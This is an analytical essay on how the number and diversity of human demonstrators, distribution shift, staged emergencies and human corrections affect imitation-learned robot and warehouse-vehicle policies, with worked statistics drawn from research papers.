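Another response is to find more people. Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Task Generalization of Temporal Convolutional Networks*, combined JIGSAWS with two other datasets to reach 28 people and excluded each in turn. If none of 28 randomly chosen people has a habit, the upper bound on its frequency falls from 31% to 10%. But the three datasets cover different exercises, and no more than 12 people performed any one exercise.

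Hutchinson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gesture-recognition models trained on JIGSAWS generalised poorly to recordings from other bench-top exercises or from real operations. Holding out a JIGSAWS surgeon for testing changes the person but keeps the exercise, robot and camera position the same.

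## Experiments on demonstrator and environment diversity

JIGSAWS has too few surgeons to show how accuracy on new people depends on the number of people in the training data. An experiment on that question has to vary the number of demonstrators while keeping the amount of data fixed, and vary people and places separately. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *EgoVerse*.

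The dataset contains 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people who wore head-mounted cameras while doing tasks by hand. For the diversity experiments, one laboratory recorded a separate set with 16 people and 16 scenes, in which people either folded a T-shirt or placed a cup on a saucer. In these experiments, which did not involve a robot, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's hand movements over the next second. They then measured its average error on recordings of people who were not in the training data.

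### More people for the same hours of data

One experiment used two hours of training data from a single scene, split equally among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, so each person's contribution fell from 120 minutes to 7.5. Another used eight hours from eight scenes, supplied by 4, 8 or 12 people. A third used four hours from 4 or 8 people in 4 to 8 scenes, and tested the network on new people in new scenes. Punamiya and colleagues report the errors only in charts, so the ranges in the table are approximate.

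| Training data | Tested on | Error, T-shirt | Error, cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, one scene, 1 to 16 people | New person, same scene | 0.080 → 0.055 | 0.083 → 0.068 |
| 8 hours, eight scenes, 4 to 12 people | New people, same scenes | 0.054 → 0.051 | 0.125 → 0.113 |
| 4 hours, 4 to 8 scenes, 4 or 8 people | New people, new scenes | 0.087 → 0.072 | 0.120 → 0.100 |

In the single scene, going from 1 to 16 people lowered the error by about a third for the T-shirt and about a fifth for the cup, though the cup's improvement was uneven when there were few people. With eight scenes, tripling the number of people lowered the error by only about 6% for the T-shirt and 10% for the cup.

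In the third experiment, demonstrations from eight people gave better results than demonstrations from four on the T-shirt task, but the advantage shrank as the number of scenes grew. On the cup task, demonstrations from four people gave slightly better results. Punamiya and colleagues suggest that the cup task is so constrained that extra people may add more noise than useful variety.

The errors are hard to interpret because the charts show them in metres, but the formula in the paper squares the differences. An error of 0.06 could therefore mean 6 centimetres or, if the unit is really square metres, about 25 centimetres. Comparing errors within one task and one test is safer than relying on their absolute values.

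The single-scene experiment also tested on 7.5 minutes of recordings from one new person. Sixteen demonstrators are more likely than one to include somebody who moves like that person, but another test person could have given a much larger or smaller improvement. The eight-scene experiment is better evidence because it tested several new people. However, the paper lists 3.75 minutes for each of the 12 people in each of the eight scenes, which adds up to six hours instead of eight. If 3.75 minutes is correct, the network did better with a quarter less data, which makes the case for more people a little stronger.

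### Whether lower prediction error means better behaviour

Prediction error on new people can fall without any improvement in how well a machine would do the task. Suppose that a policy learns the average habit of its k demonstrators. In the notation used earlier for the variance between operators and within one operator's runs, its expected squared error on a new person is

σ_w² + σ_b² · (1 + 1/k)

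The part of the expected squared error that depends on demonstrators' habits falls from 2σ_b² with one demonstrator to 1.06σ_b² with sixteen, because averaging over more people gives a better prediction for someone new. But averaging good movements may produce a bad one. If half the operators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average path goes into the pillar.

This formula doesn't fully explain the *EgoVerse* results. It predicts that the second demonstrator brings more than half of the total improvement, but Punamiya and colleagues found larger gains at higher numbers of demonstrators for the T-shirt. Their network also generates one possible movement at a time instead of an average. Still, the formula is a reason not to treat their errors as a substitute for robot trials, and they list the lack of such trials as a limitation.

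Other studies found the same measure unreliable. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports that prediction error on held-out data often did not correlate with a robot's performance. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021) compares many versions of each policy saved during training. Choosing the version with the lowest prediction loss on held-out data, or the last version, gave success rates 10% to 100% below those of the best version.

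### A claim that no such study exists

Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) state in *HubEgo-100K* that no controlled study of "egocentric pretraining" has yet varied the number of demonstrators while keeping the total hours of video fixed. They work for Hub Labs, a data company, and the paper presents the company's dataset of 10,124 hours of head-camera video from 12,227 people.

The sentence is defensible as worded because Punamiya and colleagues trained directly on the task they tested. They leave pretraining, which means training a model on broad data before adapting it to a particular robot or task, to future work. But they did vary the number of demonstrators while keeping the hours of head-camera recordings fixed. Amirian and colleagues cite *EgoVerse* elsewhere as a dataset but leave its experiments out of their discussion of demonstrators, so a reader could easily conclude that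 there is no controlled evidence at all.

They also suggest that their dataset could fill the gap, because it labels each recording with its contributor. But it would be poorly suited to separating the effects of contributors from those of environments. Each person recorded in their own workplace or home, and the dataset counts each combination of person and setting type as one environment, so an experiment with more contributors would almost always have more environments too. In the laboratory set of Punamiya and colleagues, by contrast, several people performed the same task in the same scene.

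### More places and objects

Punamiya and colleagues also trained on 1 to 16 scenes with a fixed pool of people, using between 3.75 and 60 minutes per scene, and tested on new people in new scenes. More scenes lowered the error for both tasks. Beyond a moderate amount of data, more minutes in the same scenes helped little. At a fixed number of minutes per scene, doubling the scenes also doubles the data, so part of the improvement from adding scenes could come from the extra data. Their design allows a fairer comparison with total data held equal, since one hour could come from one scene at 60 minutes or from 16 scenes at 3.75 minutes each.

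Lin and colleagues ran a much larger study on a real robot. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests. The two tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mat. The training data came from up to 32 objects, 32 environments, or 32 environments with a different object in each. Testers ran the policies in no fixed order and scored each step of the task. Every test used objects or environments absent from training.

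The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

Y = β · X^α

Here Y is 1 minus the score, X is the number of objects, environments or environment-object pairs, and α is negative. Each doubling of X therefore reduces Y by about the same fraction. The robot generalised more easily to new objects than to new environments. With eight training objects, it scored above 0.8 on unseen objects in both tasks.

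More demonstrations in the same conditions soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. In another experiment, with 16 environments and four objects in each, it levelled off at 800, again 50 per environment but only 12.5 per pair. The number of demonstrations needed may therefore depend more on the number of environments than on the number of pairs. Lin and colleagues expect harder tasks to need more than 50.

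They then tested their recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair on two new tasks. Four people collected all the data in an afternoon. In eight new environments, the robot folded towels successfully in 87.5% of test runs and unplugged chargers in 90%. This is good evidence that a policy can work in new places without demonstrations from many people.

The power law is less certain than the general trend because each fit has only six points, none beyond 32 training environments or objects. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues extrapolate that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they had. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations. The tests also covered only eight environments. Success in pouring water averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between environments, so a rough 95% interval for the average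 over new environments is 69% to 100%.

Later findings about environments are mostly similar. Amirian and colleagues describe an experiment in which the developers of π0.5, a large robot model, varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations. They also report a 2026 study that found no consistent gain from more diverse scenes, objects or interactions among 200,000 video clips, possibly because the clips had no recorded actions. Hub Labs offers long lists of scenes, so it has an interest in its review's conclusion that more varied environments help, although the review includes the contrary result.

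For the warehouse, the findings of Lin and colleagues suggest that 400 runs in one building are poor preparation for other buildings. Fifty runs in each of eight buildings would probably be better preparation, but either dataset would contain about two emergencies.

### When more operators make a policy worse

The dataset that Mandlekar and colleagues built has almost the same structure as the warehouse's. Six operators of varying skill each supplied 50 demonstrations per task by remotely controlling a simulated robot arm, and one experienced operator supplied 200 for comparison. The researchers trained plain behaviour cloning, which uses only the current observation, and a version with a recurrent network, which also uses earlier observations from the run. The table gives success rates for training on the expert's demonstrations first, then on the six operators'.

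| Task | Plain behaviour cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Moving a can | 95% → 86% | 100% → 100% |
| Fitting a square nut on a rod | 79% → 53% | 84% → 78% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 17% → 11% | 71% → 65% |

Policies given the exact positions of the objects generally did worse with 300 demonstrations from six people than with 200 from one, except on tasks where they always succeeded. When the policies used camera images instead, memory protected less against this drop in the hammer task, where the success rate of policies with memory fell from 72% to 42%.

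The comparison changes skill, the number of people and the number of runs at once. To examine skill separately, Mandlekar and colleagues sorted the six operators into better, okay and worse pairs. On the nut task, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 59% of runs after training on the better pair's 100 demonstrations. Adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations lowered that to 47%. For behaviour cloning with memory, the same addition raised success from 66% to 73%.

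Neither change is conclusive by itself. Each figure averages three training runs, with 50 test runs per saved version, and Mandlekar and colleagues report the best version's result, which overstates success. The 12-point fall is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and the 7-point rise could easily be chance. But for policies with memory, adding the worse pair's demonstrations also improved results in the other three comparisons, so the opposite effects on the two kinds of policy seem real.

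The less skilled operators may also have had more influence than their number of runs suggests. Their runs took longer, so a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad runs can consist mostly of data from the bad ones.

### Coverage and disagreement

Diversity seems to help in some experiments and harm in others because the word covers two different things. Demonstrations can vary in their conditions, such as the building, the light or the object. They can also vary in what people do under the same conditions. For a policy f that predicts one action from an observation o, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

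E[(a − f(o))²] = E[(ā(o) − f(o))²] + E[Var(a | o)]

where a is the recorded action and ā(o) is the average action that demonstrators take on observation o. The first term measures how far the policy is from that average. Varied conditions reduce it in new places, because the policy has more often seen something similar. The second term measures how much the demonstrators' actions differ on the same observation. More recordings can't remove it, and bringing in operators with different habits increases it.

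This agrees with the earlier theoretical result that variation between equally good actions, such as passing a pillar on either side, does almost no harm to learning. That result applies to policies that can represent both choices. Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies restricted to a single predicted action did considerably worse on data from several operators than policies that could represent several distinct actions. A policy that chooses a side at random also has to stay with its choice, or it may start left and then turn right. Remembering the last few seconds helps it do so, which would explain why memory reduced the harm from mixing operators.

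Differences between people can also improve coverage. Somebody who approaches a cup from an unusual angle records what to do at positions that nobody else visits, and this can help the policy to recover after a small mistake. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, studied this trade-off by measuring how varied the paths of a robot's hand were. They first shifted, rotated and rescaled each path so that differences in the object's position did not count. They then calculated

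H_G = ln d + ln Σλ

where Σλ is the total variation between the paths and d is the effective number of independent ways in which they differ. Both terms matter, because paths may differ in many tiny ways or in one large one.

In their simulation, a motion-planning program generated the demonstrations by sending the hand through a random point on a circle above the object. H_G was 2.90 with straight approaches. It was 3.67 with the largest circle and approaches from any direction, so the product of d and the total variation had about doubled. With the same circle but a single direction, H_G was 3.00. The size of the detour and the spread in its direction can therefore vary separately.

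Luo and colleagues report that success first rose and then fell as H_G increased, both in simulation and on real robots. The best level of variety was lower for easier tasks, larger datasets and models with more prior training. For a large pretrained model, more variety only reduced success. They argue that coverage does little to improve a policy that is already good at a task, but ambiguity can still make it worse.

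That could also explain why, in *EgoVerse*, data from four people worked slightly better than data from eight on the cup task, while data from eight worked better on the T-shirt task. There are fewer useful ways to move a cup to a saucer. A robot experiment in the same paper is also consistent with this explanation. Adding recordings of human hands to the training data of three robots generally improved performance but made one robot worse at packing groceries. The human demonstrators opened the bag with both hands and then filled it, whereas that robot's own demonstrations used one gripper to hold the bag open while the other filled it. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the decline, but they did not test this by changing the strategy.

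Amirian and colleagues summarise older work with similar findings. One study found that success is often lower when actions in the same situation are less consistent. Another found that pooling data from several robots and operators made a single task harder to learn, but that pooling data from many tasks overcame the problem.

### Disagreement or lack of skill

A simpler explanation of the results of Mandlekar and colleagues is that policies learn bad actions from bad operators. An experiment with equally skilled operators could distinguish this from the effect of disagreement between operators. Suppose all eight warehouse operators drive equally well, but four pass a blocked aisle entrance on the left and four on the right. An engineer trains one policy on 200 runs from the first group, another on 200 runs from the second, and a third on 100 runs from each. All three should do equally well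 if only skill matters, but if disagreement matters, the third should do worse, and telling it which side to take should remove most of the difference.

This test requires operators of equal skill. If their skill differed, an engineer could add an input that identifies the operator and then set it to the best operator. Both explanations would predict an improvement, so the result would not distinguish between them.

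Luo and colleagues' simulation comes close to the required experiment because a single program produced every demonstration. The decline at high variety is therefore hard to attribute to bad demonstrators, although wide detours may also be harder to copy for other reasons. The results with memory also suggest that bad actions are not the whole problem. Bad actions alone would not obviously explain why the worse operators' runs hurt policies without memory but helped policies with it. Skill still matters, since both kinds of policy did much better when trained on only the better pair of operators than on only the worse pair.

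### What the averages leave out for rare events

These experiments all measure average success or average prediction error on ordinary tasks, not how the response to a rare event depends on the number of demonstrators. The single-scene test in *EgoVerse* was shorter than four warehouse runs, and Lin and colleagues tested each policy 40 times in their object experiments. An event as rare as a person stepping out would probably not occur in either test.

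Lin and colleagues found that performance levels off at 50 demonstrations per environment, but this is not a guide to when to stop collecting demonstrations of emergencies. Even 32 warehouses with 50 runs each would provide only about eight emergencies. A policy could stop improving at ordinary deliveries long before it had seen enough emergencies to learn from.

Disagreement between operators may also harm learning more when examples are few. If half of the operators brake for a person and half steer around, a dataset with two emergencies has a 50% chance of containing one of each response, which leaves the policy no majority response to learn from. With 50 emergencies, both responses would appear many times, and a policy that can represent both would have a reasonable chance of learning them.

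The managers could reduce this ambiguity by agreeing in advance that every operator will brake, while letting the people, the light and the loads vary as much as possible. The recordings would then no longer show how operators naturally respond, but a vehicle that only has to stop doesn't need that information. Punamiya and colleagues report a similar approach for the industrial part of their dataset, where collectors asked people to use a consistent strategy and to avoid hesitation and corrective movements. The second instruction has a drawback for safety, because recordings of corrective movements are among the few that show how to recover from a mistake.

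## When deployment differs from the demonstrations

The 400 demonstrations come from one building, and most of the calculations so far assume that the vehicle will stay there. Using it at a second site would be a distribution shift, and according to Zeng and Dong, imitation-based driving systems have proved brittle under such shifts.

### Three kinds of shift

The mix of ordinary situations may change. The second site might have narrower aisles, dimmer light and more pallets of bottles, although a good operator would still respond to any given view as they would at the first site. Statisticians usually call this covariate shift.

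The hazard may become more or less frequent. If staff at the second site pick goods on foot in the same aisles, a person might step out in one run in four instead of one in 200. A person in the path looks the same as before, and the right response is still to brake. This is a special case of a changed mix, but it is easier to correct because it requires only one new number, the hazard rate.

The right response may also change. Suppose vehicles at the second site carry tall, unsecured loads that topple under hard braking, and the aisles are wide enough to steer around a person. The vehicle should then respond to the same camera image by steering instead of braking, and more recordings from the first building would only reinforce braking.

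The probability of recording observation o with action a is P(o) · P(a | o). The first two kinds of shift change P(o), while the third changes which action is right for a given o.

Compounding error also takes a policy into unfamiliar states, even when the building hasn't changed. To distinguish it from the effect of a new site, an engineer could let an operator drive at the second site and log what the policy would have done at each moment. If the policy disagrees with the operator, its earlier mistakes can't be the reason, because the operator was driving.

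### Reweighting the demonstrations

If only the mix or the hazard rate has changed, the managers can reuse the old data by giving each run a weight:

w = (probability of such a run at the new site) / (probability of such a run in the data)

Two of the 400 demonstrations, or 0.5%, contain the hazard. At a new site where a quarter of runs contain it, we can estimate the average by taking a weighted average of the demonstrations. Each hazard run gets a weight of 0.25/0.005 = 50, and each of the 398 ordinary runs gets 0.75/0.995, or about 0.75.

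Unequal weights make this estimate less precise. If the outcome of each run has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². An average of n equally weighted runs has variance σ²/n, so the reweighted data are worth

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

runs. Here Σw is 400 and Σw² is about 5,226, which gives an effective sample size of 31. The clustering of runs by operator would reduce it further.

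The managers could instead stage the hazard in 100 of the 400 runs and then reweight the data to match a site where it occurs in one run in 200. Each staged run would get a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary run about 1.33, so the effective sample size for estimating an average would be 303. That is only about a quarter less than 400, and the data would contain 100 examples of braking for a person instead of two.

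| Hazard runs among 400 | Hazard rate at the new site | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 303 |
| 2 | 25% | 31 |
| 1 | 25% | 16 |
| 0 | 25% | 400 |

The last row shows how the formula can mislead. When a dataset has no hazard runs, the managers can weight only the ordinary runs. These all get the same weight, so the formula gives a perfect score even though a quarter of the runs at the new site have no counterpart in the data. The correct weight for a hazard run is still 50, but there is no run to apply it to. As calculated earlier, 13% of datasets of this size contain no hazard runs.

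Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give the two conditions for this kind of correction. Every case that can occur at the new site must also be possible in the source of the data, and the right answer for each case must be the same in both places. A real dataset can meet the first condition and still contain no examples of a case, because the case only has to be possible. The site with the unsecured loads fails the second condition. Braking hard is the wrong response there, and a weight of 50 on a hard stop makes the policy more likely to do it.

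### A general bound on error under shift

Reweighting requires knowing how the two sites differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that does not require this. It covers choices between two options, so suppose that the policy decides once per run whether to make an emergency stop. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate policy h satisfies

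ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 · √((2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the policy's error rate at the new site (the target), and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the original building (the source). The managers can estimate ε_S(h) from recordings that show the right decision.

The term d̂ measures the difference between the two sites by how often the candidate policies disagree with each other at each site. For any pair of policies, an engineer can measure the disagreement rate at both sites and take the difference. The largest difference over all pairs is ½ d̂. This needs only unlabelled data, meaning observations without the right decisions, because the engineer can check whether two policies disagree on a camera image without knowing which is right.

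The square-root term accounts for sampling error in d̂ when the engineer estimates it from m unlabelled observations from each site. In this term, d is the VC dimension of the set of candidates, which is the largest number of cases that they can sort into the two options in every possible way. For a rule that stops when an object comes closer than some adjustable distance, d is 1. Even then, with 400 runs from each site and δ = 0.05, the term is 83 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 190,000 runs from each site.

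The last term, λ, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single candidate achieves. If it is large, no candidate works well at both sites, and a policy trained only on data from the first is unlikely to work well at the second. Calculating λ requires knowing the right decisions at the second site, so unlabelled data aren't enough.

The proof compares h with the candidate h\* that achieves λ. Let d be the true divergence that d̂ estimates. At the new site, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½ d higher than in the original building. In the original building, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

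Suppose there are only two candidate policies, one that stops for people and one that never stops. They disagree in 0.5% of runs in the original building and in 25% at the busier site, so ½ d̂ is the difference, 24.5 percentage points. The first policy is always right, so λ is zero. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on the second policy's error rate at the busier site is 0.5% + 24.5%, or 25%, which is exactly its error rate there.

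Now suppose that people step out in 0.5% of runs at both sites, but that an emergency stop is always wrong at the second site because of the loads. The images look alike, so ½ d̂ is zero. A policy that stops for people makes no errors at the original site but makes the wrong decision every time someone steps out at the second. This failure appears only in λ, which is just 0.5% because the bound limits the average error over all runs.

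Recording some demonstrations at the new site would help with both problems. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise α times the error on target data plus 1 − α times the error on source data. With a larger α, the difference between the sites matters less, but the learner relies more on the smaller dataset. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using either dataset alone or weighting all examples equally. For the warehouse, a few dozen runs at the second site could show whether ordinary driving still works, but they would show the right response to a hazard only if the hazard occurred.

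### Staged emergencies

The effective sample size of 303 is valid only if staged hazard runs are like natural ones. Reweighting corrects for how often the hazard occurs, but it can't correct for operators reacting differently because they know the hazard is coming.

The usual figures for car drivers suggest that they take much longer to start braking for a surprise than for an event they expect. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) quotes a review from 2000 that put the time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something entering the driver's path. A warehouse vehicle moving at two metres a second would travel another metre and a half in the extra time.

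Other measurements don't fit these figures well. Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová (2022), in *Evaluation of Driver’s Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, tested 30 young drivers with an animal that ran out from behind a tree. The drivers did not expect it, but they braked after 0.73 seconds on average, which is the review's figure for an expected event. Čulík and colleagues suggest the drivers were fast because nothing distracted them. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made any obstacle less surprising.

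Markkula and colleagues argue that a driver's reaction time is not fixed but depends on the urgency of the situation. They analysed recordings from real traffic, starting with 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, and measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view relative to its size in that view. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after urgency reached a certain threshold, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. Much of the apparent delay in earlier studies may therefore come from measuring from a point before the danger was visible. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) makes the related point that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure reaction time. A staged emergency should therefore match a natural one in urgency as well as surprise.

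Even the instructions given to participants can remove the surprise from a test. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises two studies of reactions to "unexpected" pedestrians because the researchers had told drivers to look out for obstacles and brake as fast as possible.

Surprise also affects what people do. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator. In one trial the pilots knew it was coming, and in the other the researchers had led them to expect a test of spatial disorientation. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when surprised, although they had practised it shortly before. Half the pilots met the surprise first, so practice doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers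 also drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments just before the surprise stall, so distraction may account for part of the difference.

Drivers also react differently when a hazard is repeated. Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, rolled a one-metre gym ball in front of 41 drivers twice during a drive. Twenty-eight drove a real car on a track and later a simulator, and 13 drove only the simulator. All groups braked harder the second time. In the simulator-only group, 76% responded to the second ball by braking alone, and none by steering alone. Drivers braked about 20% more often in the simulator than in the real car, but only the real car produced signs of stress, such as a heart rate about five beats a minute higher.

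If eight warehouse operators share 100 staged emergencies, each faces 12 or 13, and at most the first is a surprise. So at least 92 of the 100 recordings would show an operator who has encountered the staged hazard before.

This may not be a drawback for training, since the vehicle should brake as an alert operator would, without the delay of a surprised one. The greater risk is that operators start slowing before the person is visible, perhaps because they notice a colleague waiting behind a rack. The policy may then learn to react to the colleague, who won't be there in a natural emergency. Varying the place and time of the staged events, and including runs where nothing happens, should reduce this risk.

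Expectation matters more if the managers use the recordings to describe how people react, for example to claim that the vehicle brakes sooner than a human operator. Staged recordings would probably make the operators look faster than they are in natural emergencies. Johansson and Rumar corrected for this in *Drivers' brake reaction times*. They timed a large group of drivers who expected to brake, and tested a small group both with and without warning. They then multiplied the large group's times by the ratio of the small group's unwarned times to its warned times. The warehouse could do the same with a few operators, although a single ratio assumes that surprise slows everyone in the same proportion.

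### How detailed operating records must be

Once the vehicle is in use, its operating record becomes evidence of its safety, but a record can lack details that would change the conclusion. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study one such detail, the type of failure made by a safety monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). Some records give the type of each failure, while others give only the number of failures.

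Their model treats decisions as independent, with a fixed probability P of a false positive and Q of a false negative. An assessor wants to be 95% confident that the total failure rate, P + Q, is below some bound b. As noted earlier, giving a probability for a rate requires a prior. Salako and Muhammad ask the assessor only for a few beliefs, and then use whichever prior consistent with them gives the lowest confidence. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference, and its result has the form

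confidence = a · L₂ / (a · L₂ + (1 − a) · L₁)

Here, a is the assessor's initial confidence that the monitor meets its design target. L₂ is the lowest probability of the observed record for any monitor that meets the target, and L₁ is the highest probability of that record for any monitor with a failure rate above b.

In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion. The assessor also believes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the monitor never fails, all versions of the analysis give the same answer, because the type of failure doesn't matter. By their formula, 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion requires about 840 million decisions without a failure. The rule of three, which uses no prior, would require 3 billion.

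The type matters after a single failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a bound just above the design target, and then fails once. The table shows how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | about 10 billion |
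| Type known, each type has a minimum rate | about 10 trillion |
| Type known, only the total rate has a minimum | no number is enough |

A vehicle making ten decisions a second would need about 32 years of continuous driving to make 10 billion decisions, and about 32,000 years to make 10 trillion.

Knowing the type of mistake makes the assessor less confident, because a good monitor might almost never make that type. If the monitor misses a person, for example, a sceptic can argue that a good monitor would practically never do that, so this one must be bad. Without a minimum rate for each type of mistake, L₂ can be zero, which makes the confidence zero too. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred can't consider this possibility, and so reaches a more optimistic conclusion.

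The result depends less than one might expect on the minimum of one in 10¹⁵, which looks arbitrary. By the same formula, a minimum a thousand times higher would still require nearly 6 trillion further decisions. Whether there is a minimum at all matters much more, and evidence for one that small seems hard to find. Salako and Muhammad suggest using tests of comparable systems and expert judgement, and they stress that their targets are illustrative.

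If the type is missing from the record, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Recording the type from the start would avoid this, but it can be difficult. When a vehicle stops and nobody is hurt, the outcome doesn't show whether the stop was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened if the vehicle had kept going, so the log must include what the sensors detected before the stop. The model assumes that these judgements are correct.

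Assuming that decisions are independent can also make the conclusions too optimistic. In another of their examples, the assessor has some doubt about independence. The worst-case confidence then rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because even a bad monitor could go months without a failure if conditions stayed easy, such as during a quiet season. The analysis also assumes constant failure rates, so without a model of what has changed, it applies only between significant changes to the software or the surroundings. A failure-free record from the first warehouse therefore can't support the same claim about the second.

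## Getting more out of few rare examples

The 400 demonstrations contain about two emergencies, and waiting for more is slow. The managers could instead stage hazards, correct the policy while it drives, generate artificial demonstrations, or start from a model already trained on other data. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing recordings.

### Recording hazards on purpose

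Oversampling means recording a rare situation more often than it naturally occurs. Suppose a hazard occurs in one run in 200. Recording 60 natural emergencies would take about 12,000 runs, or 400 hours of driving. If a colleague instead pushes a dummy into the vehicle's path on every run, recording 60 emergencies takes two hours. Staging therefore cuts driving time by a factor of 200, and by more for rarer hazards.

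Staging also spreads the examples evenly. With the twenty equally common hazards considered earlier, 60 staged runs can include three of each. The 12,000 natural runs would also include three of each on average, but would typically miss one kind.

The managers can stage only the hazards they have thought of. If they have listed twelve of the twenty hazards, they can stage each of those twelve five times, but two in five natural emergencies will still be of a kind they never staged. Only ordinary runs can record hazards that are missing from the list.

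Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how much extra recordings of rare situations improve a driving policy. They sorted two million driving demonstrations into 23 types of situation, then added recordings of two types that their policy handled badly while keeping the total number of demonstrations constant. Doubling the number of examples of these types reduced the error in the predicted path by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 22.8% to 32.9%. They added a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

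For comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that the average error over all situations was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the total number of demonstrations, so doubling the dataset reduces the average error by 12% and quadrupling it by 23%. A few thousand well-chosen recordings therefore reduced the error in a rare situation by about as much as millions of extra recordings would reduce the average error.

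These figures measure how closely the predicted path matched a human driver's. When the policy controlled a simulated car, its safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, although the prediction error kept falling. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a later study in which the two kinds of measure agreed better. Judging by their labels, the two situations also seem to be moves between main and side roads, which are difficult but not emergencies.

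The added demonstrations were new recordings. The rebalancing experiments showed that training more often on the same few examples is much less reliable. Staging also assumes that staged hazards resemble natural ones and that operators react to both in similar ways.

### Correcting the policy while it drives

In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues published DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects data while the policy is in control. Engineers train a policy on the existing demonstrations and let it drive. A person then supplies the right actions for the situations the policy gets into. The engineers add these to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. This counters compounding error, because the new data include the right actions for states that skilled operators rarely reach. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when the policy is about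 to fail, and the engineers add only the takeovers to the dataset.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compares HG-DAgger with ordinary demonstrations on eight robot tasks, such as hanging up a mug and making microwave popcorn. For each task, the researchers added either 100 demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections to the same starting dataset. They collected the corrections in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. Average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the extra demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections. In the six tasks on real robots, the policies failed in 55 of 150 test runs after extra demonstrations and in 8 of 150 after corrections, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

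This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem about questioning the demonstrator, because these operators could usually rescue the run after a mistake.

Success can depend on which parts of a corrected run are added to the dataset. When Ai and colleagues also trained on the policy's own actions between takeovers, success in a simulated task with strawberries fell from 92.8% to 10.8%, probably because the policy copied its own mistakes. In the other simulated task, the same change made almost no difference.

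Their study also had three operators with different levels of experience each correct a mug-hanging policy over three rounds of 25 runs. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works for people of varied experience. But the share also depends on how readily an operator steps in, and it doesn't measure how often the final policies succeeded. Even if the method worked for all three, it could still fail for up to 63% of operators (95% upper bound).

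Other evidence suggests that people often give poor corrections. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues asked 42 people to teach a simulated car to reach a ball. With DAgger, participants used a steering wheel to show what the car should have been doing, and the car ended on average 12% closer to the ball than with behaviour cloning. They also tested a version that first measured how each person tended to err, such as by steering too late or too far, and adjusted the corrections accordingly. With that version, the car ended 28% closer than with behaviour cloning. The adjustment helped most when people corrected late.

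Late corrections would be a serious problem in an emergency. Suppose a person steps out, the warehouse vehicle fails to brake, and the supervisor takes control one second later. At two metres a second, the vehicle has already travelled two metres. The correction shows hard braking that starts two metres too late, and does not show what the vehicle should have done when the person first appeared.

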